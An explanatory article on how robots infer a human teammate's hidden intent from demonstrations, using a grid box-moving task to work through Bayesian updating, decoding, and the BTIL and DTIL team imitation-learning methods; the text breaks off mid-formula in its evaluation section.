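# Inferring a Teammate's Intent in Shared Human-Robot Tasks: What Demonstrations Can and Cannot Reveal

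## What is a teammate's intent, and how do actions reveal it?

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to do next from their actions. It matters in human-robot collaboration because the robot has to pick the right action at the right moment, often without instructions. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, give the example of a factory where a person sets out car parts and a robot welds them. The robot could wait for a command or until the parts are in place. If it could estimate which stage of the assembly the person has reached and where the next part will go, it could get ready in advance. Many systems learn to make such estimates from demonstrations. A demonstration records the sequence of situations in one run of the task and what each team member did in each situation.

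### The box-moving task

Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, study the problem with a small example. Alice, a human, and Rob, a robot, share a seven-by-seven grid room and have to bring three boxes to a flag as soon as possible. At each time step, each of them takes one of six actions: step in one of four directions, try to pick up or put down a box, or stay idle. The boxes are so heavy that the teammates must lift each one together and then walk in the same direction to move it. They therefore have to agree on which box to move next and which path to take, but none of the six actions lets them discuss it.

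The task derives from cooperative box-pushing, which Kube and Zhang introduced to robotics in 1997. In it, robots that cannot communicate have to move an object that none of them could move alone. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012), a 2007 conference paper that went online later, made box-pushing a benchmark for decentralised planning, the branch of AI that works out in advance how several agents should act when each has only a partial view. In the paper's grid world, one robot can push a small box, but the large box moves only if two robots push at the same moment. A small box in the goal area earns 10 points and the large one 100. Each robot loses 0.1 points per time step, and 5 points whenever it walks into a wall or a box it cannot move. One action in ten fails, and a robot sees only the square in front of it. Earlier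 algorithms could not handle even a small version with 100 states.

In that benchmark, a single planner computes the behaviour of both robots, so neither has to infer the other's intent. Planning should be even easier for Alice and Rob, since both can see the whole room. A solver could compute the best joint plan before they start, and if both followed it, they would never get in each other's way. Seo and Unhelkar point out that real teams seldom work like this. People cannot compute such a plan, may have had no chance to agree on one, make mistakes, and have different preferences. Rob therefore has to infer what Alice is currently trying to do, which the benchmark did not require of its robots.

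Talking about that problem takes five terms that are easy to run together.

| Term | Meaning | A case that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | What the whole team is trying to achieve | Alice and Rob both want every box at the flag soon, but Alice walks to the top-left box and Rob to the bottom-left one. They have one objective and two intents. |
| Intent | What one member is currently trying to do next | Halfway across the room Alice turns from one box to another. Her intent has changed, while the objective and her role have not. |
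| Role | A member's standing part in the team, such as leading or following | In two runs both head for the top-left box. Alice chose it in one run and Rob chose it in the other. The intents match across the runs, and the roles do not. |
| Policy | The probability of each action, given the situation and the member's intent | Two people want the same box. One walks straight to it and the other wanders. They share an intent and differ in policy. |
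| Reward | The number with which a model scores what happens | One designer deducts a point per time step. Another pays 150 points minus the finishing time at the end. The rewards look different and express the same objective. |

Papers also call intent a subgoal, a subtask, a mental state or a latent state, where "latent" means that no sensor records it. In the box task, intent is the next target. The five targets are three places to pick up a box and two kinds of place to put one down, the flag or the spot the box came from. An intent label is a record of what Alice had in mind at a given step, obtained, for instance, by asking her.

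Intents are misaligned when they do not fit together. With heavy boxes, Alice and Rob's intents are misaligned whenever they have different targets. Seo and Unhelkar built a second task, Cleanup, which replaces the boxes with rubbish bags light enough for one person to carry. In Cleanup, intents are misaligned when both teammates go for the same bag while others are still on the floor. Whether identical or different intents are misaligned therefore depends on the task.

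The term "reward" can apply at two levels. The team has a joint reward for moving the boxes. To program Rob, Seo and Unhelkar also wrote a separate reward for each intent, such as reaching a particular box, and computed Rob's behaviour from those rewards. A reward that explains why someone is walking left may therefore differ from the team's joint reward.

### A model of the room and a model of Alice

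The standard model of the room is a Markov decision process with several agents. It lists the possible states, each of which records the positions of Alice, Rob and the boxes, and the actions available to each team member. It also gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and the reward the team receives jointly. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the team reached that state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The team's shared objective is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

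The model of Alice adds her intent, a part of the situation that Rob cannot observe. It requires a probability for each intent at the start, her policy, and her intent dynamics, which are the probabilities that she moves from one intent to another given what has happened. In Seo and Unhelkar's version, these dynamics can depend on both teammates' actions, so Alice may give up on the top-left box because she sees Rob walking away from it. The grid has 38,988 observable states, so with five intents the policy must specify action probabilities for nearly 200,000 combinations. That is too many to write by hand, and learning them when intent is hidden is a separate problem.

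Whatever the source of the numbers, they should allow for the fact that Alice will not always take the best step. The usual device is a noisily rational policy, which researchers also call Boltzmann-rational or softmax:

P(action | state, intent) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action, intent))

Q, the value of an action, is the total reward Alice can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards in pursuit of that intent. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for agents in a simulated kitchen and describes the extremes of β. As β approaches zero, the model treats the other agent as acting at random, and as β grows without limit, it treats the agent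 as a perfect optimiser.

To see what β does, suppose Alice can go only left or right, her box is on the right, and the value of an action is minus the number of steps then left to the box. A step right takes her one step nearer and a step left takes her one step further away, so the two values differ by two. With β = 1, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to go right as left, or 88% against 12%. With β = 0.1, the ratio falls to about 1.2, or 55% against 45%. A step right is therefore strong evidence about her target in the first case and very weak evidence in the second. A wrong β distorts every inference that uses it, even if the rest of the model is correct.

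In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) studied people steering a robot arm by joystick and fitted β to pilot data. They wanted β to account for everything that makes such steering imperfect, including awkward controls, physical impairments and obstacles. The fitted value, 0.045, depends on the scale of their action values, so it cannot be carried over to another task.

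### From one step to a probability

Once Rob has a policy for each intent, he can run it backwards. The policy gives the probability of an action if Alice has a certain intent. Rob wants the probability of the intent now that Alice has acted. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(intent | action) = P(action | intent) × P(intent) / P(action)

Suppose Rob initially thinks Alice is 50% likely to want box A and 50% likely to want box B. Alice takes a step that has probability 0.7 if she wants A and 0.1 if she wants B. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. These add up to 0.40, the overall probability of the step, so the probability that Alice wants A rises to 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%.

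Before her next step Alice might change her mind. Suppose she does so with probability 10%. She wants A next either because she wanted it already and stayed with it, or because she wanted B and switched: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80. Rob goes into the next step with 80% on A. Both operations fit into one line, which Rob can repeat at every step:

new belief(x) ∝ P(action | state, x) × Σ over x′ of [P(x | x′) × old belief(x′)]

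Here x is the current intent, x′ is the intent one step earlier, and P(x | x′) is the chance of going from x′ to x. Jain and Argall derive this rule from two assumptions. The first is that, given the current goal, what the robot observes now does not depend on what it observed before. The second is that the current goal depends on the past only through the previous goal. They too set the chance of switching at 10% and spread it evenly over the other goals. A chance of zero would describe a person who never changes goal. With two boxes, a chance of 50% would mean that Alice picks a target at random at each step, so her earlier actions would not help predict her next target.

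Now suppose Alice takes a step that brings her equally close to both boxes, so the step is equally probable under either intent. Rob's estimate stays at 80%, because both sides are multiplied by the same number. But Alice could have switched intents in the meantime, so before her next step his estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. After five such steps, it is about 60%.

Allowing for switching limits Rob's confidence when Alice is steady but helps Rob recognize when she changes goals. However long she walks towards A, Rob can never put more than 90% on A for the next step. Suppose she takes five steps towards A, each with the example's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, and then two steps towards B with those probabilities reversed. With the 10% allowance, Rob ends at about 87% for B. Without it, Rob still gives A more than 99%, because the five steps towards A outweigh the two towards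 B.

Jain and Argall saw this problem in practice. Twelve novices steered a robot arm towards one of several objects and in some trials changed target on the way. An older method, which scored the whole path so far against each goal, was often wrong with high confidence after a change. The update with switching did significantly better on a measure that penalizes confident errors, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the share of time they were correct. The study also shows that a belief can combine more than one kind of evidence. The simpler form of the update used only the distance from the arm to each object. People finished their tasks faster with a fuller form that also multiplied in the probability of their joystick commands.

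Rob also has to know when to hold back, since help towards the wrong box can be worse than none. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, which after Alice's first step would be 87.5 − 12.5 = 75 percentage points. Their robot arm gave no help when the gap was below 30 points, and supplied 70% of the steering command when it was above 90. People seem to be similarly cautious. When the twelve participants watched recorded arm movements and named the target, they were right more often than wrong and frequently said they were not sure. The fuller algorithm was correct more of the time than they were.

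In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2018 method to cooking, with 30 recipes and a cook who may abandon one for another. Over 870 pairs of recipes with simulated cooks, it was slower to settle on the new recipe than their own method, which looks explicitly for the moment of change. They also ran one trial of each method on a physical robot, in which the cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait and the older filter lagged until the final step. The size of the gap should not count for much, because the cook was one of the researchers and the filter was their adaptation of a method for joystick steering. Their explanation is more useful. Some actions, such as fetching yogurt, fit both a smoothie and a parfait. The filter compresses everything the cook has done into one probability per recipe, so after a switch it cannot go back and sort out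 which earlier actions still belong to the new dish.

Overlap of this kind is common. Wang and colleagues note that several intentions can produce the same action, and Ghose and colleagues call actions that serve only a few of the possible goals "differentiating actions." The box task has both kinds. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) use a later version of the task, with a truck in place of the flag, and observe that a person carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck. Someone with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. If two of the boxes are in the same corner, Alice can cross most of the room before Rob can tell which of the two she is heading for, and he can't find out sooner just by watching.

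### Estimating live and decoding afterwards

So far, Rob has been inferring Alice's intent in the middle of the task, using only her past steps. A researcher with a recording of the finished run can use decoding, which means finding the sequence of intents that, as a whole, best explains everything Alice did.

Trying every sequence is hopeless. The runs that people produced in Seo and Unhelkar's experiment averaged 68 steps, and five intents over 68 steps make more than 10⁴⁷ sequences. Dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem out of stored answers to smaller ones, gets round this. For each step t and each intent x the algorithm stores a score V, the probability of the best sequence that ends in x at that step:

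V(t, x) = P(action at t | state, x) × max over x′ of [P(x | x′) × V(t − 1, x′)]

For each intent Alice could have had one step earlier, the algorithm multiplies the stored score by the probability of moving from that intent to x. It keeps the largest result, records which earlier intent produced it, and multiplies it by the probability of what she then did. After the last step, it picks the intent with the highest score and traces the recorded intents back to the start. With five intents, this takes 25 comparisons per step, because the algorithm keeps only the best sequence ending in each intent. A lower-scoring sequence with the same ending can never overtake the best one later.

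Decoding and live estimation can disagree about the same moment. Suppose Alice's first step has probability 0.4 if she wants box A and 0.2 if she wants B, and her second has 0.1 and 0.7. The starting odds are even and the chance of switching is again 10%. After the first step Rob's live estimate is 67% for A. With both steps on record there are four possible sequences:

| Intents at steps 1 and 2 | Calculation | Probability together with the actions |
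|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| A, B | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
| B, A | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| B, B | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.063 |

The best explanation is that she wanted B all along and began with a slightly roundabout step. Rob's first estimate was reasonable, because A was more likely given only the first step. For the same reason, a method's accuracy on complete recordings can overstate how well a robot could have inferred intent in time to act.

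A system that has to act during the task can use only the live estimate. Seo and colleagues built an AI coach called Socratic that watches Alice and Rob. In their version, each teammate sees only part of the room, and the coach sees all of it. At each step, the coach estimates both teammates' intents from the run so far. It then compares the score it expects if they keep those intents with the score of a team that has the best common target, and it interrupts only if the gain would exceed the penalty for interrupting by a set margin. In trials with people, the coach raised team scores, though one participant complained that a suggestion came too late and wasted a few moves.

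### Two families of methods

The Bayesian update is one of two main ways to infer intent from actions. Hoffman and colleagues' review groups it with other probabilistic models, which treat intent as a hidden variable and infer it using explicit probabilities. Some of these models make a single estimate, such as which object a hand is reaching for. Others, like the box-moving model, track an intent as it changes and can combine the estimate with the robot's choice of what to do next. The second group in the review consists of neural networks and other forms of supervised learning, which train on examples with known answers and map observations directly to intents. In one example from the review, Choi and colleagues trained a network on a person's arm pose and gaze to produce a map of where on the table the person is likely to put an object down. The robot commits to a position once the uncertainty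 is small enough.

A probabilistic model can be inspected, because anyone can look up the probability it assigns to a given step under a given intent. But its answers depend on the modeller's choices and starting probabilities, and Hoffman and colleagues judge the basic sequential versions less accurate than neural networks. Neural networks can capture relationships that nobody specified, but they need a lot of data, good data about people are hard to collect, and large networks are difficult or impossible to interpret. Hoffman and colleagues' review mostly covers work on physical robots from the three years before it appeared and leaves out learning from demonstration, so its judgement about accuracy does not settle which approach is better for learning from recorded teamwork. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) still divides the field in the same way and names the same weaknesses,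 which are assumptions about behaviour for probabilistic models and the supply of training data for neural networks.

Probabilistic models can be learned as well as written by hand. Seo and Unhelkar's method, for example, learns its probabilities from demonstrations. A system can also combine both approaches. Ghose and colleagues planned the robot's actions with an explicit list of goals but estimated the probability of each recipe with a trained classifier, which picked the right recipe out of 30 for 86.8% of the test sequences. The classifier learned from 300,000 action sequences that the researchers had generated from the recipes, whereas Seo and Unhelkar's experiment with people yielded 66 runs of the box task. When people must spend time producing every example, the structure that a probabilistic model imposes may be worth the risk that part of it is wrong.

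Both families usually start from a short list of possible intents. Hoffman and colleagues call the notion of intent "complex and ill defined" and criticize most current work for reducing it to a choice among a few goals, positions or strategies. In the 1990s, researchers used belief-desire-intention models to try to represent false beliefs, conditional plans and lasting aims. Alice might intend to fetch the near box unless Rob is already closer to the far one, or she might only mildly prefer one box. If Rob can choose only from five targets, Rob has to record the conditional plan as a switch between two boxes and the mild preference as a firm aim.

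## How can a system learn a teammate's behaviour when intent is hidden?

In every calculation so far, Rob already had a policy for each of Alice's possible intents. With a real teammate, he has to learn those policies from demonstrations.

If every recorded step were labelled with Alice's intent, Rob could learn her policy by counting. To find out how often she goes left from a certain square when she wants box A, he would take the steps she made from that square with that label and calculate the share that went left. Without labels, he would have to infer her intents using Bayes' rule, which requires the policy he is trying to learn.

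The usual solution is to start with a guess and refine it. Rob uses his current policy to estimate the intent behind each step, then recomputes the policy as if those estimates were data. He repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximization, and all the learning methods below are versions of it.

### The Agent Markov Model

The earlier model of Alice, with her hidden intent, is an Agent Markov Model, which Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, introduced for a single agent. In symbols, the team version has four parts for each member:

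- X, the finite set of intents;
- b(x), the starting probability of intent x;
- T(x′ | s, x, a, s′), the intent dynamics, meaning the probability that the next intent is x′ if the member had intent x in state s, the team took the joint action a, and the room then changed to state s′;
- π(aᵢ | s, x), the policy for the member's own action aᵢ.

Together, the parts form a model that can generate a run. The model draws Alice's first intent from b and then an action from her policy. The room changes, the model draws her next intent from the dynamics, and the process continues with her next action. A demonstration records everything in this process except the intents.

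The recipe does not require Alice to act sensibly. The noisily rational policy needed a value for every action and a rationality parameter β, but here the policy can be any set of probabilities. A run in which Alice and Rob get in each other's way is therefore still good evidence of how Alice behaves. However, such a flexible model rules out very little. Unhelkar and Shah warn that several models can explain the same behaviour equally well, so a method that relies on behaviour alone can miss the true one. Their learning method accepts partial knowledge about the agent as a constraint. For instance, a designer might fix Alice's policy for one intent and leave the others open.

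Seo and Unhelkar extended the model to teams by giving each member its own intents, dynamics and policy. Earlier methods for learning from teamwork left out hidden factors, assumed all members share them, or assumed they stay fixed for the whole run. None could represent Alice and Rob setting off towards different boxes until one gives way. Another extension, *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022), lets behaviour depend on several hidden factors that change over time. Alice could then have, for example, both a target and a varying willingness to follow Rob.

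### From counts to a policy

Seo and Unhelkar's Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL) stores Alice's policy as a table with one row for each combination of state and intent, and each row lists the probabilities of her six actions. Before training, each row has a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.

A Dirichlet distribution has one parameter w for each action, and its density at the probabilities p₁ to p₆ is proportional to p₁^(w₁ − 1) × … × p₆^(w₆ − 1). Observing an action multiplies the density by that action's probability, which raises the exponent by one. Learning from labelled steps is therefore just addition:

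w(action) = u + number of times Alice took that action in this state with this intent

Here u is the prior parameter, which Seo and Unhelkar set to 1.2 for every action in the box task. As its final estimate, BTIL takes the mode, the list of probabilities at which the density is highest. If every parameter is above one, the mode is:

estimated probability(action) = (w(action) − 1) / (sum of all six w − 6)

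A prior parameter of 1.2 thus has the same effect as 0.2 imaginary observations of each action. The table shows how one row changes as observations of a single action accumulate.

| Observations in this row | w for that action | Estimate for that action | Estimate for each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.17 (one sixth) | 0.17 |
| Half | 1.7 | 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41 | 0.12 |
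| One | 2.2 | 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Ten | 11.2 | 10.2 / 11.2 = 0.91 | 0.02 |

Suppose Alice steps right, and Rob considers it equally likely that she wanted A or B. BTIL counts the step as half an observation for each intent, adding 0.5 to "right" in the row for A and in the row for B. If both rows were empty, the estimate for "right" rises from 0.17 to 0.41 in each. A labelled step would have raised it to 0.55 in one row and left the other unchanged. Rob learns from the unlabelled step that Alice tends to go right from this spot, but not how her behaviour differs when she wants A rather than B.

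The prior matters most where data are scarce. In Cleanup, the task with light rubbish bags, Seo and Unhelkar set it to 1.01, so a single observation of an action raises its estimated probability to 0.95. Data are usually scarce. Their 44 training runs with people on the box task contain about 3,000 steps, but the policy table has 194,940 rows, so at least 98% of the rows have no data and stay at one sixth for every action. Each row has its own counts, so BTIL does not apply what it learns about one square to the next.

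### Estimating the missing intents

To share out an unlabelled step, BTIL needs the probability of each intent at that step given the whole run, which neither live estimation nor decoding supplies. It gets the probabilities by going through the run twice, once in each direction. For a single team member, with T(x | x′) as shorthand for the intent dynamics, the two passes are:

F(t, x) = P(action at t | state, x) × Σ over x′ of [T(x | x′) × F(t − 1, x′)]

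B(t, x) = Σ over x″ of [T(x″ | x) × P(action at t + 1 | state, x″) × B(t + 1, x″)]

Here x′ is the intent one step earlier and x″ the intent one step later. The forward message F is the joint probability of everything Alice did up to step t and her having intent x at that step. The backward message B is the probability of everything she did afterwards if she had intent x at step t, and it equals one at the last step. Multiplying F by B and scaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each intent at step t given the complete run.

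The two-step run used to compare live estimation with decoding shows the difference. Alice's first step had probability 0.4 under intent A and 0.2 under intent B. Her second had probability 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. The probability that she switched intent between steps was 0.1.

| First step | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Backward | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64 |
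| Product | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Probability given the whole run | 33% | 67% |

The live estimate after this step was 67% for A, but decoding assigned the step entirely to B. BTIL splits the count, adding one third to the row for A and two thirds to the row for B.

The intent dynamics need the probability of each pair of consecutive intents, which the same messages supply. In this run, Alice stayed with A with probability 18.8%, went from A to B with 14.6%, went from B to A with 1.0%, and stayed with B with 65.6%. These fractions become counts in a second table, which has its own Dirichlet priors. The full updates are:

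w for the policy(s, x, aᵢ) = u + Σ over all runs and steps of P(intent is x at t) × [state is s and the member's action is aᵢ at t]

w for the dynamics(s, x, a, s′, x′) = u + Σ over all runs and steps of P(intent is x at t and x′ at t + 1) × [state is s and joint action is a at t, and state is s′ at t + 1]

A statement in square brackets equals one if it is true and zero otherwise. If a run has labels, the probabilities are also zero or one, and the formulas reduce to counting.

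### Running the loop

BTIL alternates between the two calculations. It computes the parameters w from the current intent probabilities, then uses w in the forward and backward passes to update those probabilities. The passes use exp(E[ln π]), the exponential of the average log-probability under the Dirichlet distribution, rather than the mode. This value accounts for how little data a row may have. After one observation, it makes an action twice as probable as in an empty row, compared with 3.3 times for the mode, so BTIL draws weaker conclusions about intent from that row than it would with the mode.

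A small example shows how a label spreads to unlabelled data. Suppose Alice does two one-step runs, starting from the same spot and stepping right in both. She reported that she wanted A in the first run, and the second has no label. If BTIL initially splits the unlabelled step evenly between A and B, "right" has 1.5 counts under A and 0.5 under B. This makes the step 1.58 times as probable under A, so the estimated probability that she wanted A in the second run rises from 50% to 61%. The next round raises it to 64%, and further rounds level off near 65%.

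Without the labelled run, "right" would have half a count in each row. The two rows would be identical, so the estimate would stay at 50% however long the loop ran. Alternating can enlarge a difference between intents, but it needs one to start from, which can come from labelled steps or an uneven initial guess.

BTIL uses mean-field variational inference to approximate the exact posterior, which is too large to compute, with the closest product of simpler distributions. This treats the policies, the dynamics and the unlabelled intents as independent of one another given the data. The closest product is the one with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that can never exceed the log-probability of the data. Each update optimises one factor while the others stay fixed, so the score never falls, but it may stop at a lower value than a different starting guess would have reached. The product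 also omits any dependence between factors. In the small case above, a policy for A that strongly favours "right" and an intent of A in the second run make each other more likely, which independent factors cannot represent. When the score stops improving, BTIL returns the mode of each row.

### The cost of the tables

Seo and Unhelkar give the computational complexity of the forward and backward passes as O(h|X|^(2n)), where h is the number of steps, |X| the number of intents and n the number of team members. The exponent is 2n because BTIL relates every combination of the members' intents at one step to every combination at the next. Alice and Rob each have five possible intents, so they have 25 combinations, and each step takes 25 × 25 = 625 calculations. A third teammate with five intents would raise this to 15,625.

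Most of this work is avoidable. In the model, Alice's next intent depends on her present intent and the recorded states and actions, but not directly on Rob's hidden intent. The two chains of intents are therefore independent given the recording, so a program can handle them one at a time, with 2 × 25 = 50 calculations per step. BTIL already decodes each member's intents separately.

Memory was the more serious obstacle. The full intent dynamics need an entry for every combination of current state, current intent, joint action, next state and next intent. In the box task, that is 38,988 × 5 × 36 × 38,988 × 5 ≈ 1.37 trillion entries for each team member, or about five tebibytes. Seo and Unhelkar therefore dropped the next state, which leaves about 35 million entries. Alice's next intent then depends on the current state, her current intent and both teammates' actions.

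This simplification loses nothing if the state and the actions determine what happens next, but it can lose information when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a box sometimes slips when Alice and Rob lift it, and Alice gives up only when it slips. The reduced table can record how often she gives up after an attempted lift, but not that she does so only when the box slips.

Even the smaller table is almost empty after 3,000 steps. The prior is the same for all five next intents, so in a combination that no demonstration contains, BTIL gives Alice a 20% chance of each. This treats her as if she picks a new target at random, so anything Rob had inferred about her target no longer helps him predict the next one. A prior that favoured staying with the same target would be more realistic, because people usually stick with one for several steps.

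### Replacing tables with practice

Tables also make a learned policy fragile when a robot or a simulated teammate acts on it. In a state that never occurred in the demonstrations, the policy selects actions at random. One odd move can take the agent off the recorded paths, and random moves then take it further away, a problem known as compounding error. *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* (Seo, 2024) outlined a successor that would replace the tables with function approximators, such as neural networks, and add practice runs to the demonstrations. Seo planned to develop a single-agent version first, and it appeared as an algorithm called IDIL. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) presented the team version, the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL).

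DTIL is also meant for teams whose members see only part of their surroundings. It therefore replaces the state s in each member's model with an observation o of what that member can see. The policy becomes π(a | o, x), and the dynamics become ζ(x | o, x⁻), the probability of the current intent x given the current observation and the previous intent x⁻.

DTIL begins each round by using its current model and the dynamic programming described earlier to infer the most likely sequence of intents for every unlabelled run. It then treats that sequence as a label. In the two-step example, it would assign both steps entirely to B, whereas BTIL assigns a third of the first step to A. DTIL does this separately for each team member in O(nh|X|²) time, so an extra teammate adds to the computation rather than multiplying it.

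It then runs the current models of all team members together in the task and records what they observe, intend and do. Finally, it adjusts the models to bring the frequencies in these practice runs closer to those in the demonstrations. The relevant frequencies are an occupancy measure:

ρ(o, a, x, x⁻) = (1 − γ) × Σ over t of γᵗ × P(observation o, action a, intent x and previous intent x⁻ at step t)

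Here γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. Dividing one frequency by another recovers the model. If Alice sees a certain scene and wants A in 3% of the weighted steps, and in 2.4% of all weighted steps she also steps right, her policy gives "right" a probability of 2.4 / 3 = 80% when she sees that scene and wants A. Seo and Unhelkar prove that, if the task and the teammates' models are fixed, only one model of a member produces a given set of these frequencies. Matching the frequencies exactly would therefore mean matching the demonstrator's policy and intent dynamics.

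Comparing frequencies helps with compounding error because it takes account of where the model goes. Suppose the learned Alice drifts into a corner that no demonstrator visited. The demonstrations contain no action to copy there, but the time the model spends in the corner makes its frequencies differ from the demonstrators', so the update pushes it towards choices that keep it out.

To make the adjustment, DTIL splits it into two ordinary imitation problems. In the first, the learner reproduces the action given the observation and the current intent. In the second, it reproduces the choice of the next intent given the observation and the previous intent, treating that choice as an action. DTIL solves both with IQ-Learn, an existing imitation algorithm that learns a value for each choice and derives the probabilities from the values. Many rival methods instead train a second network to distinguish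 real behaviour from imitations and reward the learner when its imitations pass as real, which often makes training unstable.

In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) compared this split with a variant that learned actions and intents as one combined choice. They used the 66 runs of the box task with people and treated Rob as part of the environment. The split version scored −68, the same as the people, and the combined version scored −152. Part of that gap may come from a workaround that the combined version needs when actions come from a fixed list. But the split version also did much better in a task with continuous movement, where the workaround does not apply.

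### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Splitting the update means that improving the policy could worsen the match for the intent dynamics, or vice versa. The convergence theorem for DTIL gives conditions that prevent this and ensure that the overall mismatch never increases from one round to the next.

One condition is that each update changes the networks only slightly and that their outputs vary smoothly with their parameters. A developer can largely arrange this by choosing a low learning rate. The other condition concerns the demonstrators' frequencies, which DTIL has to estimate because the demonstrations lack intents. There are three ways to fill in the complete set:

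- combine the estimated frequencies of observations and consecutive intents with the current policy;
- combine the estimated frequencies of observations, actions and intents with the model's probabilities for the previous intent;
- combine the recorded frequencies of observations and actions with the model's probabilities for both intents.

The theorem requires all three to give nearly the same result. No setting ensures this, and early in training, when the model is poor, there is little reason to expect it.

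Seo and Unhelkar conclude that, under these conditions, DTIL converges to a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve. The mismatch must level off because it never rises and cannot fall below zero, but proving that it does so at a local optimum takes a further argument. Even a local optimum may be far from the best solution. The target is also an estimate. When Seo and Unhelkar proved the corresponding theorem for IDIL, they noted that it guarantees only a local optimum of an approximate objective.

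The proof that only one model fits the frequencies applies to frequencies that include the demonstrators' real intents. DTIL has only the intents that its own model inferred, so the proof does not close this gap. If the model consistently mistakes one intent for another, it can still closely match the frequencies computed from those mistaken inferences. Without any labels, the model can swap two intents, which is one reason to collect some labels.

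### What each method needs in advance

The two team methods start from different information.

| | BTIL | DTIL |
|---|---|---|
| Intents | A finite list | A finite list |
| Task | A finite list of states and actions | A simulator, or the real task, in which the learned team can practise |
| Demonstrations | The full state and everyone's actions at each step | What each member could see and did at each step |
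| Intent labels | Optional, for some of the runs | Optional, for some of the runs |
| Form of the model | Tables with Dirichlet priors | Neural networks |
| The next intent depends on | The current intent, the state and everyone's actions | The current intent and the member's next observation |

BTIL's formal inputs also include the team's reward and the probabilities of the room's changes, but learning depends on neither. The reward appears in none of the updates, and the probabilities multiply every intent's score by the same number, so they cancel. BTIL can therefore learn from recordings alone. DTIL needs no reward either, but in the box task the extended version of Seo and Unhelkar's paper allows it up to 100,000 steps of practice. That much practice is easy in a grid world but impractical with a real person in Alice's place, so a developer would need a simulator that reproduces how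 the room responds to both teammates.

Both methods are limited by their fixed list of intents. Seo writes that it is often unrealistic to assume the set of possible intents is available, and the DTIL paper adds that a single value may be too simple to represent a real subtask. An intent missing from the list also distorts the learned policy. If Alice sometimes pauses to check whether Rob is following, and the list has no intent for checking, the policy learned for one of the boxes will include hesitation that has nothing to do with that box.

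BTIL and DTIL also assume that intent is the only thing a member carries over from one step to the next. This assumption is mild for BTIL, where everyone sees the whole room, but stronger for DTIL. In DTIL's version of the box task, Alice's observation lists a box outside her view as "not observed", even if she helped deliver it a minute earlier. Her observation includes her own last action, and Rob's if he is nearby, but not where she last saw him. If a person went back for a box because she remembered leaving it there, her action would appear in the model as a change of intent with no visible reason.

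*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) separates choosing a goal from acting on it. It uses imitation to learn how to reach each goal, then reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by reward, to learn which goal to pursue with the current teammate. One variant also trains a network to predict the teammate's actions. The separation assumes that the best way to reach a goal is the same for everyone, while the best goal depends on what both teammates want. It saves data when people move efficiently, but fits less well when one person walks straight to the box and another wanders, because they then differ in how they pursue the same goal.

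*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) aims to remove the need for a simulator by applying expectation-maximization to recordings alone. One of its methods groups demonstrations by the hidden reward that seems to drive them and learns a policy for each group. Another, called THEMES, divides each run into stretches with different rewards, much as BTIL and DTIL allow intent to change during a task. Islam tested THEMES on data from a tutoring system and from clinical care, where practising on students or patients would be unacceptable. However, these methods model a single decision-maker, so they would need to be extended to represent Alice changing her target because of what Rob did.

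## How much did the box-moving experiments recover?

In 2022, Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on simulated teams and on people working with a simulated robot. In the box task with people, it decoded the target correctly at 80% to 86% of steps. In 2025, they tried it on a harder version of the task, where it decoded about 90% of intents, but the team policy it had learned never delivered all the boxes in time.

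### Two tasks and two measures

The 2022 experiments used the box task, which Seo and Unhelkar call Movers, and its rubbish-bag variant, Cleanup. Cleanup has the same actions and number of targets, but because either teammate can carry a bag alone, it has more than 450,000 combinations of state and intent, compared with about 195,000 in Movers.

One measure of success was decoding error, the share of steps at which the decoded intent differs from the true one. If Alice wants box A for six steps and then box B for four, and the decoder places the switch one step late, it is wrong at one of the ten steps, so the error is 0.1.

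The other measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true policy p and the learned policy q:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ p × ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

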